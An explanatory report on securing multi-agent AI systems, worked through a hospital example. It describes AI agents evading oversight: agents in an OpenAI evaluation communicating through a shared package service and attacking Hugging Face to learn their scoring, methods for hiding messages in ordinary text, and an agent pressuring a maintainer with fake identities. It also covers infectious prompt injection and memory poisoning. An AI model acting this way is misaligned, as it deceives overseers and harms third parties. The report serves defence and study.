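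*Agent Smith* (Gu et al., 2024) argued that a single manipulated image could spread exponentially through a million agents. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that a text instruction could copy itself from agent to agent within a team.

Such attacks can also spread between agents with different owners. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes Morris II, an attack in which an email makes an AI assistant leak data and forward the email's instruction to the next assistant. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an organisation usually can't see how an infection travelled through other organisations' agents before reaching its own.

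### When an outbreak grows

Suppose each infected agent writes to five others, and each of them accepts the instruction and passes it on with probability 0.3. One infected agent then causes

$$R = 5 \times 0.3 = 1.5$$

new infections on average. After ten rounds at this rate, a single infection would be causing about $1.5^{10} \approx 58$ new ones per round. A check that stops 40% of the infectious messages lowers $R$ to $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, and the outbreak tends to die out. In general the check has to stop a share of more than $1 - 1/R$, which is a third here.

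An outbreak that dies out can still do a lot of damage. With $R = 0.9$, it infects $1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 10$ agents on average, twice as many as the hospital has. An outbreak with $R = 1.5$ has a 17% chance of ending immediately because none of the first five recipients accepts, and about a 32% chance of ending by itself at some point.

The model assumes there are always new agents to infect, which is roughly true early in an outbreak in a large network but false in a small team. In the hospital's star network, the literature agent can infect only the orchestrator, which can then infect the other three specialists. With the same acceptance rate, the expected number of further infections is $0.3 + 0.3 \times 3 \times 0.3 = 0.57$. Nearly all the protection depends on the orchestrator, because the other specialists are not at risk unless the orchestrator is infected first.

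The model also gives every agent the same number of contacts. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* summarises research on computer viruses which found that the threshold for a lasting infection falls towards zero in networks where a few members have very many links. These members are likely to catch the infection and then pass it to many others. An insurer's agent that deals with hundreds of hospitals could be such a member, so an infection could last even if the average $R$ were low.

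Acceptance is also unlikely to be a single, independent event. Agents on the same model share weaknesses, so outbreaks would reach nobody or everybody more often than this calculation predicts. Attackers can also repeat an injection. In a small test in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), an injection failed in all five attempts against a team connected by A2A, but succeeded in three of five when the testers repeated the same prompt up to 15 times. In the same paper's group chat, however, injections mostly failed, and when one agent did reveal a secret, the other two didn't repeat it. The 0.3 in the example is invented, and real values evidently range from almost zero upwards.

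Infected agents can also recover, for instance because someone clears their memory. *Cowpox* (2025) uses an equation from *Agent Smith* for agents that chat in pairs. If $r$ is the infected share, $\beta$ the chance that an infected agent infects the partner who answers it, and $\gamma$ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round, then

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = \frac{\beta\, r(1-r)}{2} - \gamma r.$$

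The factor of 2 arises because infection passes in only one direction within each pair. If $\beta$ is more than $2\gamma$, the infected share settles at $1 - 2\gamma/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, two thirds of the agents would stay infected indefinitely, while raising the recovery rate $\gamma$ above 0.15 would end the outbreak. Faster recovery can therefore replace some of the filtering.

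*AgentWorm* (2026) applies a similar model to its own attack, with five contacts per agent and a recovery rate of 5% per cycle. The model predicts that the infection would persist without ever reaching every agent. This prediction is calculated from measured success rates, and nobody has observed such an outbreak.

### What resistance costs

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, studied how malicious instructions spread among seven agents in a simulated chemistry laboratory. Once the agents had begun their normal work, the researchers sent one of them an instruction meant to cause an explosion. They never sent it to the manager agent, which had authority over the others, or to the robot engineer agent, which would probably have carried it out without passing it on.

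The study compared two kinds of defence. One added a safety instruction to each agent's prompt. The other, called a vaccine, gave each agent a false memory of having safely handled a different malicious request. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses malicious instructions, and an active version, in which it also tries to stop them spreading. A separate test measured how often agents accepted harmless but unusual requests.

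| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Unusual harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions made the agents suspicious of everything unusual. One version of GPT-4o prevented every explosion with either instruction, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with the passive one and 16.7% with the active one. With GPT-3.5, explosions became more common, and the share of runs without one fell from 86.1% to 72.2% with the passive instruction and 66.7% with the active one.

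The vaccines didn't measurably reduce cooperation, so the "tax" in the title applies only to the instructions. The active vaccine prevented explosions in only four or five more runs out of 180 than the instructions did, which could be chance. Its advantage in cooperation is far too large to be chance. However, accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation, and the study didn't measure whether the laboratory still got its work done.

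Agents mostly passed the instruction on in their own words, so a filter that matches the wording of known attacks would miss many later copies. The attacks were simple and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

### Fourteen routes and four defences

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) reports a much larger improvement. The test system has an orchestrator and five specialist agents that analyse financial documents. Paul and Nandy tried 14 attack routes with 50 texts each. The agents' prompts already included an instruction to reject unauthorised requests. An attack succeeded if the target did something outside its permitted role.

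| Where the instruction enters | Routes | Success with prompts only | Success with all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
| Results and descriptions of tools | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
| The orchestrator's coordination | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |

Overall, according to the paper, success fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. The four defences were:

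- signed messages with a record of where their contents came from
- a filter on everything that enters or leaves an agent
- tool permissions limited to each agent's role
- a monitor that looks for unusual patterns of communication.

Some of the reported figures look doubtful. Weighting the four groups by their number of routes gives the reported 31.2% without the defences, but with them it gives 3.2%, which is lower than the reported figure. Some rates also don't correspond to whole numbers of attacks. For example, the 1.2% for messages between agents would be 2.4 successes out of 200. Paul and Nandy may have run each text several times, but they don't say so.

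Paul and Nandy tested three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and report the highest rate among them for each route. The 31.2% may therefore be higher than the rate for any single model. They also used fixed attack texts, which they had refined to get past the prompts but not the four defences, and they acknowledge that an attacker who adapts might do better.

Their explanation for the signatures is also incomplete. A signature stops an outsider from forging a message, but a hijacked literature agent can still sign its summary with its own valid key. If signing really reduced successful attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%, much of the reduction probably came from the record of sources, which showed the recipient that the text came from a web page.

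The defences added 225 milliseconds to a task of about five seconds. False alarms may matter more than this delay. The filter wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless content, and a typical task has 15 messages between agents. If that rate applies to each message independently, about 30% of harmless tasks would have at least one message flagged. The paper doesn't report how many ordinary tasks the protected system completed.

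Combining several defences is still sensible, because each covers routes that the others miss. In the paper's figures, signing had no effect on attacks through poisoned tool results, and the filter had none on attacks through messages between agents. The hospital should give more weight to this difference in coverage than to the 4.2% figure.

### Memory that infects later tasks

An infectious message has to persuade one recipient after another, whereas a false entry in a shared memory only has to get in once. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the process with two steps. After session $t$, the system updates its memory $M$ with the record $\tau_t$ of everything that happened. Before the next session, it retrieves whatever seems relevant to the new request $x_{t+1}$:

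$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = \rho(M_t, x_{t+1}).$$

The retrieved text $c_{t+1}$ goes into the agent's context along with the request. If a tool returned a poisoned document in session $t$, the document is part of $\tau_t$ and its contents can reappear in any later session, so the attacker doesn't need access to the memory.

The hospital's literature agent might read an attacker's web page claiming that a certain drug needs no kidney test, and save the claim as a useful fact. A week later, the orchestrator retrieves that entry for a different patient. By then the attacker may have deleted the page. Clearing the orchestrator's context wouldn't help for long, because the orchestrator would read the same entry again in the next task.

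*SMSR* (2026) adds that agents treat retrieved memories as examples to follow, and that in a memory shared by several users, one user's entries can affect the answers everyone else gets. It cites an attack called MINJA, which inserted its entries into such memories about 98% of the time, though the harm also depends on how often agents retrieve those entries and rely on them.

Memory is hard to secure without making it less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving a lot of material helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities, and that defences against prompt injection only partly protect against poisoned memories. The hospital could keep a separate memory for each patient and store the label and source of every entry, so that staff can find and delete everything that came from a bad page.

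Agents working on the same task can also share memory through a board where they post messages and partial results. In *Terrarium*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2025) attacked a team of ten GPT-4.1-mini agents that used such boards to schedule meetings.

- One agent set out to learn private information that another had received from a third. The agent it questioned had instructions to keep the information secret, but revealed it with 100% accuracy.
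- Flooding the agents with text until they exceeded the model's limit caused an error in all 30 runs, at a fraction of the cost of the task itself.
- False messages hardly affected the schedules. The quality score was 81.8 without an attack, 81.7 with one malicious agent, and 79.1 when an outsider poisoned the messages three times. These differences are well within the margins of error.

A drop of 0.1 points doesn't support the paper's further claim that a single adversarial agent is enough to misalign the whole system. For this model and task, attacks compromised confidentiality and availability much more easily than they lowered the quality of the result. A hospital that lets an external agent post to a shared board should at least limit how much that agent can post.

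### The message board at OpenAI

Agents can also turn a shared resource into a message board on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the other agents and the internet. But the agents installed software from the same internal package service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) notes that this service wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate.

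About 1,200 agents found one another there and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation scored its tasks.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows that this wasn't the first such board:

- In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes in the package service. They used a shared login that OpenAI had given them for installing software, and needed no security flaw to do it.
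- On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an evaluation that was using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the service had broken down, OpenAI took it offline. It brought up a rebuilt version the next day, without the shared login for new tasks, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents set up a new board in the rebuilt service. The attack on Hugging Face followed from 11 to 13 July.

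Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for incidents didn't recognise the board's significance at the time.

OpenAI had isolated the agents' computers from one another, but the agents still shared the service. Their permission to install packages also let them leave messages, although nobody had authorised them to communicate. Removing the shared login blocked one way of leaving messages, but the agents still shared the service and found another way within two days. OpenAI later removed the service from that environment.

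The incident looks a little like an outbreak, because agents quickly took up the board's projects after discovering it. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours joined the attack. That figure is not a good estimate of the acceptance rate for agents in general, because most of those that came to the board had tasks that were probably impossible and were looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed there came from the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved. The agents also lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's products, and most of the activity came from an experimental model trained for persistence and collaboration.

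The agents invited one another to join the attack, and METR's excerpts show them joining even though they recognised that it was outside their task. No outsider had planted an instruction, so detecting prompt injections would have been the wrong defence.

METR's staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. They relied on AI agents to analyse most of the transcripts, and they say these agents were often unreliable. The totals are approximate because some messages were missing from their data and other boards existed. The two reports agree on the main point about the shared service.

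The hospital's agents are much less likely to plan a break-in, but they may share just as many resources. The records agent and the literature agent have separate permissions, yet both might write to the same log, use the same temporary storage or see the same calendar. For each shared resource, the hospital should check whether one agent can see anything another does there, because any such visible activity can carry a message.

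### Messages that look ordinary

Anyone who looked could read the board at OpenAI, but agents could in principle also hide a message inside one they are allowed to send. For example, an orchestrator might write either "Tuesday at nine" or "nine on Tuesday" to the insurer. If the two agents have agreed that the first means 0 and the second means 1, the choice conveys one bit, and a longer text can convey many.

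A detector can look for unusual choices, but there may be none to find. Suppose the two agents share a secret key and first encrypt the hidden message, so that its bits look random. If the sender uses those bits to choose between wordings that it would otherwise have chosen at random, its texts have the same distribution as before. Let $\delta$ be the distance between the distributions of ordinary texts and texts with a hidden message, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. With equal numbers of both, even the best possible detector is right with a probability of only

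$$\frac{1 + \delta}{2}.$$

For $\delta = 0$ this is 50%, the same as guessing. More computing power or a better model makes no difference, because the text contains no evidence. The limit applies only if the agents have a shared secret and the sender imitates its own normal choices perfectly. Real agents might do this badly enough to be detected, but a hospital can't rely on that.

Restricting an agent's choices limits how much information it can hide in a message. If a claim form offers five drugs and ten doses, the orchestrator can choose among 50 combinations, which convey at most $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ bits. Singling out one record among a million takes about 20 bits, so the orchestrator would need at least four forms. If an ordinary program copies the drug and dose from the plan that the clinician approved, the orchestrator has no choices left on the form. It could still signal by sending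 a claim early or late, unless the program sends all claims at a fixed time.

Free text is harder to limit. A separate model could reword each comment before it leaves the hospital. This would destroy a message hidden in the wording, but not one hidden in the choice of facts. Rewording might also change a medical detail. The hospital could allow comments only where a form isn't enough, and limit their length and number.

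Shared resources inside the hospital need the same treatment. Each agent can have its own temporary storage, which the system deletes after the task, and its own copy of any software it needs. Where agents must share something, limiting how often each may write to it slows any unauthorised exchange, however well disguised, but a limit of ten short entries a day would still let through a patient's name.

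## The people who instruct and approve

Several of the hospital's defences end by asking the clinician a question, such as whether to release a blood value to the insurer. That helps only if the decision is hers to make, she can see what she is deciding, and she has time to consider it. Her time runs short if agents send her questions all day.

### Four human roles

People take part in the team's work in four ways:

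- The goal-setter starts the task and says what the team should achieve. In the hospital this is the clinician.
- An expert contributes knowledge. A kidney specialist might tell the orchestrator that the patient can tolerate half the usual dose.
- An approver permits or refuses a particular action. The clinician does this when she approves the plan.
- An outsider is someone an agent contacts, such as a technician at the laboratory who receives a question about a sample.

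One person can have several roles, but the agents should keep them separate. The drafting agent can use the specialist's statement about the dose as information. If she adds "and book him in for Monday", the scheduling agent has to check whether she may book appointments for this patient, because her expertise in kidneys doesn't give her that authority. The technician is in the weakest position, since she never chose to work with the agent and may not know that it is an AI.

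The patient doesn't fit any of these roles well. He doesn't give the team a task, but the team uses his data to plan his treatment. Surapani and colleagues put people like him in the same top layer as the users who give instructions, because a person's consent can limit a task just as a request can start one.

### Whose instruction binds which agent

Suppose three people give instructions about one patient's treatment on a Monday morning. The clinician tells the orchestrator to start treatment by Friday and to send the insurer whatever it asks for. A receptionist tells the scheduling agent to move the patient from Thursday to the following Tuesday, because Thursday is overbooked. The patient writes through the hospital's website that he no longer wants the insurer to see his genetic test.

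It is better for the hospital to decide beforehand who may make each type of decision. An agent then has to follow an instruction only if whoever gave it may decide that matter, and only within the hospital's own rules. A team that always obeyed the latest instruction would miss the clinician's deadline, and one that always obeyed the most senior member of staff would ignore the patient.

| Decision | Who may make it | What the agents do |
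|---|---|---|
| Latest safe date for treatment | Clinician | The scheduling agent books nothing later than Friday |
| Room and hour before that date | Receptionist | The scheduling agent gives up Thursday's slot and looks for another by Friday |
| What the insurer may see | Patient, through the form he signed | The orchestrator stops sending the test result, and sends nothing else that the form doesn't cover |

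Separating the decisions removes most of the conflict. The receptionist can clear Thursday, but she can't choose Tuesday because that would override a medical deadline. If no slot is free by Friday, the scheduling agent should tell her and the clinician. Another patient might be able to wait, but the agent has no authority to decide that.

Somebody else might have written the patient's message, so it needs checking. The orchestrator should pause the claim at once and ask staff to call the patient, because the hospital can easily resume a claim but can't take back data once the insurer has it. Staff can also explain that the insurer may refuse to pay without the test. They have to call quickly, because a false message could still delay his treatment.

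A conflict remains when two people have authority over the same decision and disagree, for example when two doctors order different doses. An agent that chose between the orders would be making a medical decision. The orchestrator should stop that part of the task and show each doctor the other's order.

### What an approver needs to see

Suppose the clinician is asked, "Send summary.pdf to the insurer's agent?" She knows the insurer, and the file name looks harmless. She can't see that the drafting agent used the patient's psychiatric notes to write the summary. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cumulative authorisation failure. Each step looks permissible, and the violation becomes visible only when someone connects the steps.

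A better prompt would show her:

- the action, with the exact file and recipient
- the source of the request, in this case a message from the insurer's agent asking for the complete file
- the data leaving the hospital, including two paragraphs from the psychiatric notes that the patient's form doesn't cover
- the alternatives, such as sending the summary without those paragraphs or asking the patient first.

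It should also tell her whether she can undo the action. The software has to take all this information from its own records, because a hijacked agent could describe the action misleadingly. If anything changes the file after she approves it, the approval should lapse. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a human "in the loop" provides no meaningful control if that person gets involved only after the consequential change.

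Hossain and colleagues tested how much such information helps. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from a simulated agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
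| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The last drop in wrong approvals, from 32.5% to 24.2%, could be due to chance, because after adjustment the plausible range runs from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, the last two screens each led to 7 wrong approvals out of 30, which is a problem for a hospital whose data passes through several agents. None of the screens offered alternatives, so the argument for offering them is untested.

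Forbidden requests would also be much rarer in a hospital. If one request in 1,000 is forbidden, a clinician with the error rates in the last row would refuse about 142 harmless requests per 1,000 and still miss the forbidden one about a quarter of the time. She would probably soon start approving nearly everything, including the forbidden request.

### Habit and misplaced confidence

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about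 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic has a stake in this result because it was promoting an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the check would block. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and a clinician with a real patient would probably be more careful. The decline over a session seems more relevant to the hospital, though testers who clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

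*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval can reflect fatigue or pressure to finish rather than trust. Some people stop reviewing. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, actions went ahead on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

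Letting people set rules in advance can reduce the number of prompts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. People who had first written their own rules let through 60% of these seven, compared with 40% for people who decided on every action.

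The rules had little effect because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan doesn't establish why they approved more than the people without rules. Part of the difference may come from recruitment, since later participants all went into the group with rules instead of being assigned at random. An action outside the task also isn't necessarily harmful, and nearly 90% of the people who decided case by case let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight.

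Approving a treatment plan is a different job, because the clinician is checking finished work. The nearest evidence is *Looks Fine to Me*, in which Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with an agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden fault. The faulty code passed the checks supplied with the task, though the instructions warned that these covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

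Confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether someone had found the fault. Time spent was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed the fault and 5.8 when they didn't, although fixing a fault also takes time. They caught half of the hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure (12 of 24), but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the effect of a warning fades quickly, and that a clinician who has just caught one error shouldn't count on being as alert for the next patient.

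This evidence is thin for a hospital because none of the studies tested clinicians who approve the actions of a team of agents, and the error rates vary too much between tasks for any single figure to apply there. But in every study people let through much that they should have stopped, so a hospital shouldn't treat approval as a reliable safeguard.

### Counting how often agents need a person

If people become careless after many prompts, a system that asks less often may get better answers. Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of how much human help an agent needs. Let $v_i$ be the number of actions in task $i$ that break the label policy and therefore need a person's approval. If $D$ is the set of tasks that the agent completes, out of $n$ in total, then

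$$\text{HITL load} = \sum_{i \in D} v_i, \qquad \text{TCR@}k = \frac{|\{i \in D : v_i \le k\}|}{n}.$$

HITL stands for "human in the loop" and TCR for "task completion rate". Suppose the hospital's team attempts four tasks. It completes three, which need 0, 1 and 3 approvals, and fails the fourth. The load is 4. TCR@0, the share completed with no help, is 25%, TCR@1 is 50% and TCR@3 is 75%.

The agent Prudentia reduces the load on the user by taking the labels into account when it plans. Before its planner opens an untrusted text, it must write down why it needs to and which actions will follow. This can lead it to ask the isolated model a narrow question instead. If it has to read the text itself, it can either ask the user to endorse the text first or read it without asking.

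The choice depends on what the agent will do next. Endorsement reduces the number of approvals needed if several bookings will follow. If the agent only has to summarise a referral letter for the clinician, it can read the letter without asking her, because no consequential action follows.

On AgentDojo, the results with the model o3-mini were:

| Agent | HITL load | Completed with no help |
|---|---|---|
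| Basic agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| The same agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia had a larger advantage over FIDES in load (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). The load counts only completed tasks, so an agent can lower it by failing tasks. Failures explain little of the difference here, because Prudentia's load per completed task was also lower (about 0.27 against 0.50).

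On WASP, a set of tasks on simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit, Prudentia needed no approvals, while the basic agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 per task. The tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post. The agent never had to read what strangers had written, so this is close to the best case for labels.

Because no people took part, these experiments can't show whether a clinician who gets fewer requests reads each one more carefully. Every request also counts the same, whether it concerns one booking or a ten-page letter. Labels replace approvals only where the purpose is security, so a person still has to judge whether the drug is right.

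Hossain and colleagues suggest dividing the work between a program and a person. Their monitor traces which files an agent used to make another file, and compares the result with the user's restriction. It caught 107 of 120 violations in a scripted test. When it could block actions by an agent running on a small Llama model, forbidden actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs under attack, while completed ordinary tasks fell from 104 to 100. The monitor can return "unknown" if its records are incomplete, and Hossain and colleagues would send those cases to a person. At the hospital, the monitor would block whatever the patient's form clearly forbids and refer only the doubtful cases to the clinician.

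### Agents that influence people

An approver often depends on text that an agent wrote. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when that agent is working for an attacker. Its 303 participants completed realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In a medical task, a tampered questionnaire skewed the diagnosis in a report. Participants rated this attack the most serious of the nine in the study, but only 7.3% noticed anything odd.

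Warnings helped to some extent. Across all tasks, a problem was noticed by 8.6% of people who saw only a disclaimer at the start, 20.0% of those who had a reminder beside every answer, and 25.0% of those interrupted by an alert. The comparison needs caution because the paper gives the group sizes as about 100 each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. The alert also appeared only when the agent's output was suspicious, so a real system would first need a way to detect suspicious output. Li and colleagues measured whether people noticed a problem with the agent, not whether they approved its output, and a doctor might reject a skewed diagnosis for medical reasons without suspecting an attack.

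Agents can also pressure outsiders. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an agent being tested had used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer, who refused.

If the hospital's orchestrator writes to the laboratory's technician, it should identify itself as an agent, name the hospital and give the phone number of a person she can call. If she refuses, the orchestrator shouldn't try again under another name or through one of her colleagues. Telling the orchestrator this may not be enough. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, saw it try another approach and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. The hospital could store each refusal as a rule for the rest of the task and have an ordinary program enforce it.

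### Establishing who caused an act

If the psychiatric notes did reach the insurer, the hospital's log might record only that the clinician's account sent summary.pdf at 14:02. If the agents use her login, the log can't show whether she sent the file herself or which agent did, because the entry would be the same in every case. An agent with her login can also do everything she can do. Each agent therefore needs its own identity, and each of its actions needs a link to the person whose task it was working on.

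Identifying the agent answers only part of the question. An investigator would need several kinds of record:

| Question | Record that helps to answer it |
|---|---|
| Who asked for the task? | Personal login, the wording of the request, the permissions that came with it |
| Who approved the action? | The decision, its time and the screen as the approver saw it |
| Which agent acted? | The agent's own identity, the tool, the exact inputs and the recipient |
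| What led it to act? | The messages and documents in its context, with their sources |
| Whose product failed? | Versions of the model, instructions and tools, and signed messages from external agents |

Surapani and colleagues describe each tool call by the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, its target and inputs, the permissions, the time and evidence of where the content came from. According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a principal can't put things right or prevent a repetition without a detailed record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* adds the questions of who may challenge the act and what repair is still possible. A patient whose medical notes reached his insurer should be able to ask why, even if he never used any of the agents.

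A record shows the order of events, but not necessarily their cause. To test whether the insurer's request caused the disclosure, the hospital could repeat the task in a test environment with and without the request. If the psychiatric notes appeared in 15 of 20 summaries with the request and in 1 of 20 without it, the request very probably caused the disclosure. The test requires the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn by then.

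Knowing the trigger isn't enough to determine who is responsible. The insurer's agent asked for too much, the hospital had given the drafting agent access to the whole file, and the drafting agent complied. The clinician approved the message, but if her screen showed only a file name, she couldn't have known the notes were included. Without a copy of that screen, the log would make her look at fault.

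The log can become another copy of the patient's data, so it should refer to a particular version of a file instead of repeating the contents. Agents should be able to add entries but not read or change them. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could erase its traces, or agents could use the log to leave each other messages. The hospital's records cover only its own systems, so they can show what the insurer's agent asked for, but not whether an employee, an attacker or the model's own mistake caused the request. To find that out, the hospital needs to see the insurer's log, and both sides should agree on its right to do so before anything goes wrong.
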